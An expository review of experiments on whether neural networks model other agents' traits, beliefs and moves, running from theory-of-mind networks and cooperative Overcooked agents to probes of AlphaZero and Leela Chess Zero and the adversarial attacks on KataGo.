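Giving each of the five moves the same probability would produce a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. ToMnet did worse than this when given another agent's character list, so its predictions depended on that list. Because these agents differed mainly in kind and in favourite object, this is good evidence that ToMnet has an agent model of such traits. The result for the mental state lists is weaker evidence of a model of beliefs, because shuffling them also gives the prediction net the wrong information about where the agent has been. That could raise the loss even if ToMnet doesn't model beliefs.

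### A claim about higher-order beliefs

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) make the much stronger claim that neural networks can generalise spontaneously from first-order to higher-order theory of mind. They trained a small language model only on questions about first-order beliefs, and it answered questions about beliefs about beliefs far more accurately than chance.

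Their model was a transformer with about 370 million parameters, trained only on short stories. It was trained on over a million stories in each of twelve settings, with four to six characters and three or four containers. In every story, the characters enter a room, and each moves an object to a container just before leaving for good. The model answered almost 100 per cent of first-order questions correctly, and an average of about 66 per cent of second-order questions. Choosing a container at random would score 33 per cent with three containers and 25 per cent with four.

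The first-order questions do not require the model to infer what anyone saw. To answer "Where does Oliver think the object is?", it only has to find the sentence about Oliver moving the object and copy the container, so a correct answer is evidence of a successful lookup.

Second-order questions also allow a shortcut. Suppose the question is where Jack thinks Oliver thinks the object is. By Wang and Wang's rules, the answer is Oliver's container if Jack was still in the room when Oliver left, and otherwise Jack's own container. With three containers, a model that picks one of the two characters at random and gives that character's container scores ½ + ½ × ⅓, or 67 per cent, because both characters choose the same container a third of the time. With four containers, it scores 62.5 per cent.

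Another shortcut is to ignore Oliver and answer the first-order question about Jack. With four characters, there are twelve ordered pairs. In Wang and Wang's stories, the first character saw the second leave in four of those pairs. If the pairs are chosen at random, this shortcut gives the right answer for the other eight pairs and for a third of these four, or 78 per cent of questions. The table compares both shortcuts with the model's results for three containers.

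| Characters | Pairs in which one saw the other leave | Model | First character's container | Either character's container at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 67% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 67% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 67% |

In five of the six settings, the model would have scored higher by ignoring the second character. Neither shortcut matches its scores in all six, so these figures don't identify the rule it learned. But they show that a model can score well above 33 per cent without any second-order inference.

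Wang and Wang also see a parallel with human development, because accuracy fell much more from first to second order than from second to third. Choosing at random among the characters named in the question would produce a similar pattern. With three containers, this strategy would score 100 per cent when the question names one character, 67 per cent when it names two and 56 per cent when it names three. The model averaged about 100, 66 and 58 per cent.

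Larger models did better, and those with about a billion parameters exceeded 80 per cent on both second-order and third-order questions. That is clearly better than picking a character at random, but for second-order questions it is only slightly better than always using the first character's container, which averages 79 per cent with three containers.

A more informative test would use only questions in which Jack saw Oliver leave and the two chose different containers. A model that always answered with Jack's container would then score zero. Stories in which some characters leave without touching the object would also help, because a model would have to infer their beliefs from what they had seen. If a model passed both tests, researchers could use a probe to look for a record of whether Jack saw Oliver leave. Reversing that record should change the answer from Oliver's container to Jack's.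 Wang and Wang used neither probes nor interventions.

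## Do networks learn to model partners when training varies them?

ToMnet was trained to predict behaviour, but most networks that act alongside others are trained on reward. Several experiments have varied a network's partners during training, then looked in its behaviour or activations for signs that it had learned to model them.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks in a two-dimensional space. Their shared reward fell with the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent and with every collision, so the best outcome was one agent on each landmark. Each agent's network had two hidden layers and no memory. It received the agent's own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

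Matiisen and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would end up on. Probes on one agent's first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Probes on the raw input and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those on the network's output did no better than chance.

The probes beat chance from the first time step, before the other agents had done anything that could reveal an intention. A network that sees only current positions can work out, for example, which landmark each agent is closest to. That helps predict where the agents will go, but the prediction would be the same for any partner standing in the same place.

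These results come from agents trained with a modification called shuffling. In the standard version, the same three agents always trained together in the same order, and each developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. To test the standard agents with unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues paired each with two agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The table shows one training run.

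| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: share of successful episodes in which it covered this landmark | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: success rate when only this landmark was free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: share of successful episodes | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: success rate when only this one was free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: share of successful episodes | 1% | 0% | 99% |
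| Agent 3: success rate when only this one was free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48 per cent of episodes. When the only free landmark was one that an agent had rarely covered in training, the success rate was 2 to 5 per cent, even though the agent could see where the others were going.

Shuffling changes the order of the agents at the start of every episode, so a given position in the input no longer belongs to the same partner, and an agent can't rely on agent 3 to take landmark 3. Shuffled agents succeeded about as often with stubborn partners as with trained ones. Matiisen and colleagues also trained several versions of each agent, so that each agent trained with more partners. This improved results with trained partners but did not close the gap between trained and stubborn partners.

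### Self-play agents and human partners

In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, so its partners vary even less. This has worked very well in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If an agent has prepared for a perfect opponent, a human opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative game, expecting a perfect partner can lower the agent's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner chooses well, but gets 1 point when the partner doesn't.

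The experiment took place in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which many later studies have also used. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward.

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with each other and split the data in half. On each half, they trained a network to copy the players' actions, a method called behaviour cloning. One network served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first network did considerably better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

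Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with an imitation human did better than the agents trained only with other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with an imitation human could either lead or follow. But it could see which way a person was walking, so following did not require a model of that person. Carroll and colleagues leave it to future work to build agents that learn about an individual during play.

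They also discuss another explanation for their results. The imitation human behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may simply have exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play would work better. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across many environments can produce agents that cooperate effectively with people. Good cooperation with people is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything specific about people.

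### Larger pools of partners

Another approach varies the partners without human data. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of them throughout training. A new agent then trains with all of these copies, which include both clumsy and skilled partners.

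Such a pool can still leave out ordinary human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every agent in the pool learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool spoils it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained agents with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, only one of four agents, which was trained this way, beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

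Training with a varied pool of partners may also fail to produce an agent that adapts. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent may instead settle on one compromise that works fairly well with everyone. They illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the number. Bob may be paired with different Alices, and each has her own code for turning numbers into signals.

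Suppose every code uses a different signal for each number. If Bob knows nothing about the code, he guesses right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass. If he remembers earlier rounds, he needs to pass only the first time he sees each of three signals, because he can work out the fourth by elimination. He then scores about 13 points.

The objective therefore strongly rewards keeping track of Alice's code. But as the pool of Alices grew, a Bob trained with the whole pool adapted less well to new ones. Ni and colleagues think this is because a static policy is easy to learn and hard for training to move away from. If they are right, the way training proceeds can prevent a network from learning an agent model even when its partners vary and the reward is suitable.

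Their remedy is to sort partners into groups, train a specialist for each group and add recurrent networks that infer which group a new partner belongs to. In Overcooked, this system did at least as well as a single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents had a limited view. Most experiments trained the inference networks on labels such as "pick up an onion". Using labels for the six basic actions instead lowered average scores only slightly, so the system did not depend much on a description of the partner's intentions.

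### Partners who are faster at one task

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to model its partner without a built-in mechanism for doing so. They trained a recurrent network to play Overcooked, rewarding it only for the team's progress in making soup. The game had two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner had a fixed speed at each task, set by how many time steps it had to wait between actions. In training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for the two tasks. The network did not receive these waits as input.

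The network also had an unusual extra action that set its partner's task. This made the partner's speed at each task highly relevant to the reward, since a partner who is quick with onions but slow at serving should work on onions. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others.

| Agent | Memory | Training partners | Sets the partner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Many | Yes |
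| Without memory | No | Many | Yes |
| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes |
| Non-influential | Yes | Many | No |

With partners it had not met in training, the full version delivered more soup than both the agent without memory and the single-partner agent. It was also better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested what the networks remembered by training linear probes to read a partner's two speeds from the hidden state, using 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents with memory and was highest for the full version. The probes were tested on new episodes with the same 46 partners, so the results do not show whether the network encodes speed in a way that carries over to other partners.

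### When an agent cannot influence its partner

Probe accuracy was lowest for the non-influential agent. Although it had trained with the full range of partners, its memory contained less information about their speeds than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a reason to model its partner, and that control over the partner's work provides one.

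This agrees with the rule that training rewards an agent for learning about its partner only if the information changes the agent's best action. An agent that can't assign tasks can still adjust its own work to a slow partner, but it may not need to know the partner's speed, because it can look at the kitchen and do whatever needs doing next.

The rule does not explain why the single-partner agent did better than the non-influential one, because neither had a reason to distinguish between partners during training. The single-partner agent's memory may have retained traces of past events as a by-product, as untrained networks did in the bandit experiments. Probing an untrained network would have helped to settle this.

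The two agents may also have had different evidence. The non-influential agent's partner changed tasks halfway through. If this means halfway through each episode, the agent could not see how fast its partner was at the second task until then, whereas the other agents could find out at any time. This would lower the probe's accuracy in the first half, even for a network that remembered everything it saw. It is less likely to explain the results at the end of the episode. By then the non-influential agent had seen both tasks, but its hidden states in the last 50 steps were still the least clearly organised by the partner's speeds.

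The effect also depended on the agent's speed. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a faster agent learned a policy that did not depend on its partner, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. They chose a speed in between. They trained five networks for each kitchen and kept the one with the highest score. Their results therefore show that reward alone can train a network to track its partner's abilities, but not how often this happens.

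### A new partner halfway through, and a blind agent

In a second experiment, a new partner took over at a random point in half of the training episodes. In the tests, Mon-Williams and colleagues always switched partners after 300 of 600 steps, replacing one who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving. Soup production fell and then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving. The agent's hidden states also moved towards those from episodes in which it had worked with the second kind of partner throughout.

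This rules out a network that assesses its partner only at the start. But an agent that simply tried the other arrangement whenever production dropped would also recover.

The third experiment used a "blind" agent that could observe only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partner worked only on ingredients and took random actions at a rate that depended on its competence. With new partners, the blind agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A blind agent trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and one without memory delivered 1.08.

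The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 suggests that training with varied partners helped the agent cope with unreliable ones. The score of 1.08 is harder to interpret, because an agent that can neither see the kitchen nor remember what it has just done would have trouble making soup with any partner. The test was also fairly easy in that the agent only had to distinguish very good partners from very bad ones. The new partners acted at random either at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent of the time.

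Mon-Williams and colleagues point out that they used only one game and studied only simple representations, whereas people also consider how others see them. They suggest copying the agent's final hidden state from one episode into the start of another with the same partner. A probe can't show whether the agent uses the information in its memory, but if the agent adapted faster after this change, that would be evidence that it does.

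Zhang and colleagues have since found a similar result in a setting closer to ordinary cooperation, where the agent could not give its partner orders. They varied both the kitchens and the partners, and trained the network to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. A linear probe of the network's memory could identify whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of its own training, and the probe became more accurate during an episode. A probe could not recover this information from an agent trained by self-play in many kitchens without the prediction task.

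In one situation, the agent also behaved differently depending on its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it tended to put an onion in the nearest pot, relying on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained one, it tended to complete the soup in a different pot.

In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than the five others tested. When Zhang and colleagues applied their probe to these games, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had. They say the memory captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

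### A built-in model of an opponent

If training does not reliably produce an agent model, a designer can build one in. Petran and Edelkamp did this for a game in which two players compete for food on a grid and can see only nearby squares. Their agent includes a separate transformer that uses observations of the opponent to produce a heat map of where the opponent is probably going. The part of the agent that chooses moves receives this map as an additional input.

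The heat map's training labels are made in hindsight: when the opponent reaches some food, the program labels each step that led there with that location. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the heat map module before the rest of the agent. When they trained both together from scratch, the early heat maps were little better than noise. The rest of the agent learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later, even though they would have become useful.

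Petran and Edelkamp compared the agent with an otherwise similar one that had no heat map. Both agents trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food it believes to be available. The agents then played against this opponent, against a new one that picks its food at random, and against a "tracker" that sees everything and tries to reach the food nearest the agent before the agent does. The researchers also replaced the heat map with zeros to find out whether the agent used it during play.

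The table gives the agent's average lead over the ordinary agent, in pieces of food per game. One-step training updates the agent's estimates using only the next reward, and three-step training uses the next three.

| Setting | Opponent | Lead with heat map | Lead with heat map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered food, narrow view, three-step training | Same as in training | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Scattered food, narrow view, three-step training | New food-seeker | +0.31 | −0.37 |
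| Scattered food, narrow view, three-step training | Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Scattered food, wider view, one-step training | Same as in training | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Scattered food, wider view, one-step training | Tracker | +1.13 | +0.87 |
| Dense food, narrow view | Same as in training | +0.57 | +0.53 |

In the first two rows, the lead turns into a deficit without the heat map, so the agent was using the prediction during play. In the last three rows, most of the lead remains. Training was difficult in these settings, and the ordinary agent often learned badly. The module made training steadier, and the agent kept that benefit without the heat map.

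The module gave little or no advantage against the tracker where the ordinary agent had trained well. The tracker's destination depends on the agent's own position, so predicting it adds little to what the agent already knows. The module also helped very little on the map with dense food once training had succeeded, because an agent that loses one piece of food can easily find another.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the two benefits. The agent never received a blank heat map in training, so some of the loss in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A heat map from a different moment in the game would have been a useful control. The module also summarises past observations that the ordinary agent does not receive, so Petran and Edelkamp cannot tell whether training became steadier because of the goal prediction or the access to past observations.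 They trained only three agents per setting, and some differences, including the +0.12 against the tracker, are smaller than the variation between those agents.

### Learning who the other player is

The partners of varied speed in Overcooked and the opponents in the food game followed fixed rules while the agent learned. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the other player may also be learning. It used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

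The best way to play depends on the other player. Against a player who cooperates half the time regardless of what happens, defecting earns an average of 1 point a round and cooperating earns 0. Against a player who copies the agent's last move, always cooperating earns 1 point a round, while always defecting earns almost nothing after the first round.

Weis and colleagues trained recurrent networks in a mixed pool. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple players, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks had to work out from the moves alone what kind of player they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods tested.

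Either of two changes to this set-up led to mutual defection instead. In one, the networks trained only with each other. In the other, they still met the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game which simple player they faced, or that they faced another learning network. Having to infer who the other player is therefore seems to matter. Weis and colleagues tested an explanation for this in three steps.

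1. They trained a network only against the simple players. It learned to identify each one during a game and to play the best response, without any change to its weights. This is what "in-context" means in the title.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion: it took more than its share, but played so that the frozen network's attempts to adapt led it to cooperate.
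3. They trained two extortionate networks against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

A network that adapts to its partner can thus be influenced by that partner, and in the mixed pool both learning networks can be influenced this way. If they are given their partner's identity, they no longer need to adapt in this way, and the pressure towards cooperation disappears.

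The third step was less reliable with one of the two training methods, a standard one called A2C. Networks trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The first step also requires only a basic model of the partner, because a network can respond well to a simple player just by estimating how often that player cooperates after each of the four outcomes.

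### From speed and destination to belief

A partner's speed, competence and habits in the prisoner's dilemma are hidden traits, so a network that infers and uses them has an agent model. But these traits are not beliefs. Unlike Sally's belief about where the marble is, a partner's speed isn't about anything, so it can't be wrong. A destination is closer to a mental state because it resembles a goal, but it doesn't include what the agent expects to find there.

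The standard version of Overcooked gives an agent no reason to model its partner's beliefs, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. The partner's belief about a pot will normally match what is in it, so the agent can base its predictions on the pot's actual contents.

In Petran and Edelkamp's game, by contrast, the food-seeking opponents have a limited view and act on what they believe, so they may head for food that is no longer there. Suppose an opponent is heading for a piece of food, and the agent eats it while the opponent is out of sight. The opponent finds nothing there and gets food somewhere else. Steps are labelled in hindsight, so every step towards the missing food gets the location of the food the opponent eventually reached. The module therefore learns to predict where a mistaken opponent will end up, and training penalises it for pointing to the place where the opponent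 wrongly expects to find food.

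## What does board-game training teach a network about its opponent?

Several of the strongest chess and Go programs learned by playing only against themselves. This can work because both are two-player zero-sum games, in which a player can do well without knowing anything about the opponent.

### A strategy that is safe against everyone

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent. Against rock, for example, the player wins with paper, loses with scissors and ties with rock, each a third of the time. The opponent can play the same way, so neither player can guarantee an average above 0. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

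John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium with such a guarantee. One way to prove this result, the minimax theorem, is to imagine two players who learn from experience. Let A be the highest average Anne can guarantee if she has to announce her probabilities before Sally chooses, and let B be the highest average she can guarantee if Sally announces first. Announcing first can't help Anne, so A is at most B.

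1. Anne and Sally play many rounds, and both gradually shift towards the moves that would have done best so far. With a suitable rule for this, a player's average ends up at most a small amount r below what her best single move would have earned against the same opposing moves. The amount r shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.
2. Anne's best single move is the best reply to the mix of moves that Sally has used. By the definition of B, that reply earns at least B, so Anne averages at least B − r.
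3. Sally's best single move is the best reply to Anne's mix. By the definition of A, it holds Anne to at most A, so Anne averages at most A + r.
4. Therefore B − r is at most A + r, however small r becomes, and A and B must be equal.

Anne can therefore announce her probabilities and lose nothing by it. But she gives up possible winnings against a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.

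| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in one round out of five, equilibrium in the rest | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The worst opponent for a player who favours paper is one who always plays scissors. If the opponent must be either the scissors player or the rock player, always playing paper is worthwhile only when the probability of facing the rock player is above 80 per cent. A player needs an opponent model to judge that probability, but not to play the equilibrium strategy.

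In chess and Go nothing is hidden and the players take turns, so an equilibrium strategy doesn't have to be random. In principle, one could work backwards from every finished game and label each earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A correct move would then be correct against any opponent. But as in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy can miss chances to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If two moves both lead to a draw with best play and only one sets a trap, an equilibrium strategy may choose either, even against an opponent who would certainly fall into the trap.

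### How AlphaZero trains

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works.

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move. The other is a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game for the player whose turn it is.
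2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations, 800 for each move during training. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that it has rarely tried.
3. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new probability, π. The program chooses its move from these probabilities.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
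5. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum is over the moves a. The improved network then plays the next games.

The first term moves the value towards the actual result. If the network valued a position at 0.3 and the side to move went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and training lowers the value. The second term moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 but 480 of the search's 800 visits went to it, π = 0.6 and training raises p. The last term keeps the weights small.

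After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, and lost none.

AlphaZero's search covers the opponent's moves as well as its own. When it is the opponent's turn, the search presents the board from the opponent's side to the same network. The simulated opponent is therefore a copy of AlphaZero, with the same knowledge and the same gaps in that knowledge.

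The network's input also contains no description of the opponent. For chess, it consists of the pieces in the current and seven preceding positions, the colour to move, castling rights and a few counters. The earlier positions could in principle show that the opponent has just made a beginner's mistake. But in training, the opponent is always the latest version of the network, so there are no beginners to recognise. By the rule for the value of knowing an agent's type, the network therefore gets no extra reward for modelling its opponent.

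### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Self-play teaches the network a great deal about chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from the network's activations. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores that Stockfish uses to judge a position, such as those for piece mobility and king safety.

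"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games to probe every layer of the network at many points in training. As controls, it also probed the raw input and tried to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Early in training, the value output depended mainly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later.

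The concepts included threats, which Stockfish scores for each side. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the difference between the two scores. Tracking this difference gives a network information about what the opponent's pieces could do next, but not about whether the opponent has noticed those possibilities. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's chess games contain features that human games lack, and describes an attempt to teach the corresponding concepts to four of the world's best grandmasters.

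### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A chess program can look ahead by searching through continuations, but its network may also look ahead by itself, before any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Without search, this network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Ratings, also called Elo ratings, run from around 500 for weak players to around 3000 for the strongest.

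Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve and any that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. They called the network's move the first, the opponent's reply the second and the network's next move the third.

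Their first experiment replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with activations from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

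The second experiment examined one part of the attention mechanism that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe that compares the activations on pairs of squares. It predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, a probe for the square where that move lands was right only 15 per cent of the time.

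Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and found weaker traces of both moves. When two first moves were about equally good, disturbing the later moves of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or recognising elaborate patterns.

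*Evidence against learned search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Leela relies on learned patterns rather than calculating moves ahead. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice often works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board, without going through the moves one by one. The post tests this on 1,895 composed problems, which look unlike ordinary games and have exactly one winning move. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had found the forced win, its estimated chance of winning should have been close to 100 per cent. For problems that ended in checkmate, the estimate was around 40 per cent when Leela chose correctly and around 30 per cent when it did not. It also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, which would be odd if it were calculating the moves.

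One of the researchers on the original paper replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, although the paper's filter was designed to exclude such cases. The researcher still thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the post acknowledges that its results fit a mixture of the two, so the dispute is mostly about how much Leela looks ahead. The interventions are good evidence that Leela uses information about later moves in some tactical positions, but nobody has shown that it does so in most positions.

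Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. In these puzzles, the network still contained information about the later moves, and disturbing that information still affected the output.

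The late layers had shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's attention to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. So in many of these positions, Leela had given too much weight to threats that the right sequence left the opponent no time to carry out. Had these positions come up in training, the search would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the error.

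### Is the best reply a model of the opponent?

To look two turns ahead, a network should need some idea of what the opponent will do in between. The evidence that networks represent the opponent's reply is weaker than the evidence that they represent their own moves. Jenner and colleagues found that the squares of the opponent's reply were not as important as those of the network's own moves. They suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter, or that removing it may not make the first move look worse, since a player who overlooks the best defence still wants to attack. Cruz likewise found no significant direct effect of the opponent's moves, although probes could read some information about them. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner also mentions that one attention head seemed to respond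 to the opponent's likely moves, but this was never tested systematically.

Even if better experiments did find the opponent's reply in the network, it would still be unclear whether the network was predicting what that opponent would do or finding the best move. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the team had chosen puzzles in which the opponent has one clear response. Nearly any competent player would make that response, which is also the best one, so these puzzles can't distinguish the two explanations.

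The best reply depends only on the position, not on hidden traits such as the opponent's skill or habits. If a beginner replaces the champion mid-game, the best reply stays the same, and so does the network's representation of it. Leela has a model of its opponent in Albrecht and Stone's broad sense, because it has a function that predicts moves, but it applies the same function to everyone. This resembles one explanation that Premack and Woodruff considered for the chimpanzee Sarah's choices, that she chose what she herself would have done in the actor's place.

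The networks in these look-ahead experiments could not have adapted to an opponent, because Jenner and colleagues had retrained Leela to work from the current position alone, with no record of how the opponent had played. According to Cruz, the retrained network performed as well as the original. The original therefore can't have gained much strength by using earlier positions to identify opponents.

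### Losing to a bad Go player

Self-play gives a program no practice against players unlike itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can matter by training an attacker to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It does not play Go well, but it wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Its best-known trick involves stones that form a closed ring. The same attack works on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to use it themselves.

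KataGo's losses show that self-play had not reached an equilibrium. The lack of an opponent model does not by itself explain them, because an equilibrium strategy has no such model either, and no trick can push it below its guarantee. In the proof of the minimax theorem, a player gets that guarantee only after comparing every possible move against everything the other player has done. Go has far too many positions for that comparison, and KataGo rarely encountered the ones that led to its losses during self-play, because a player like KataGo has no reason to create them.

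An opponent model could still have reduced KataGo's losses. A person who kept losing to the same strange manoeuvre would soon become suspicious of it, but KataGo starts each game with the same weights and no memory of earlier games.

The attacker's success also doesn't show that the attacker contains an opponent model. It trained only against KataGo, so it could have learned moves that work against KataGo without representing anything about it, just as an agent with one fixed partner can learn a routine. Its success against other programs suggests that it found a weakness common to programs of this kind.

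KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The May 2024 version had trained further on positions from that attacker and a second one, but it still lost 56 per cent of its games to a third, even though it examined 65,536 continuations before each move. The later attacks used the same basic idea with a larger, oblong ring. Training on particular opponents had taught KataGo about the positions those opponents create, but it could still lose in slightly different positions.

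### Networks that predict human players

Chess training can teach a network about people if the data come from human games. Maia, a chess network from 2020, has a design based on AlphaZero's. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), its training used only human games and no tree search. Its objective is to predict the move the person made, even when it was a mistake.

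The original Maia is several networks, each trained on players in one rating band. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), does this too, and represents each rating as a mix of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. For a player rated 1500, it adds 70 per cent of the first list to 30 per cent of the second. In *Chessformer*'s comparison, Maia-3 scored 57.1 at modelling human play, against 52.0 for Maia-2 and 51.6 for the original.

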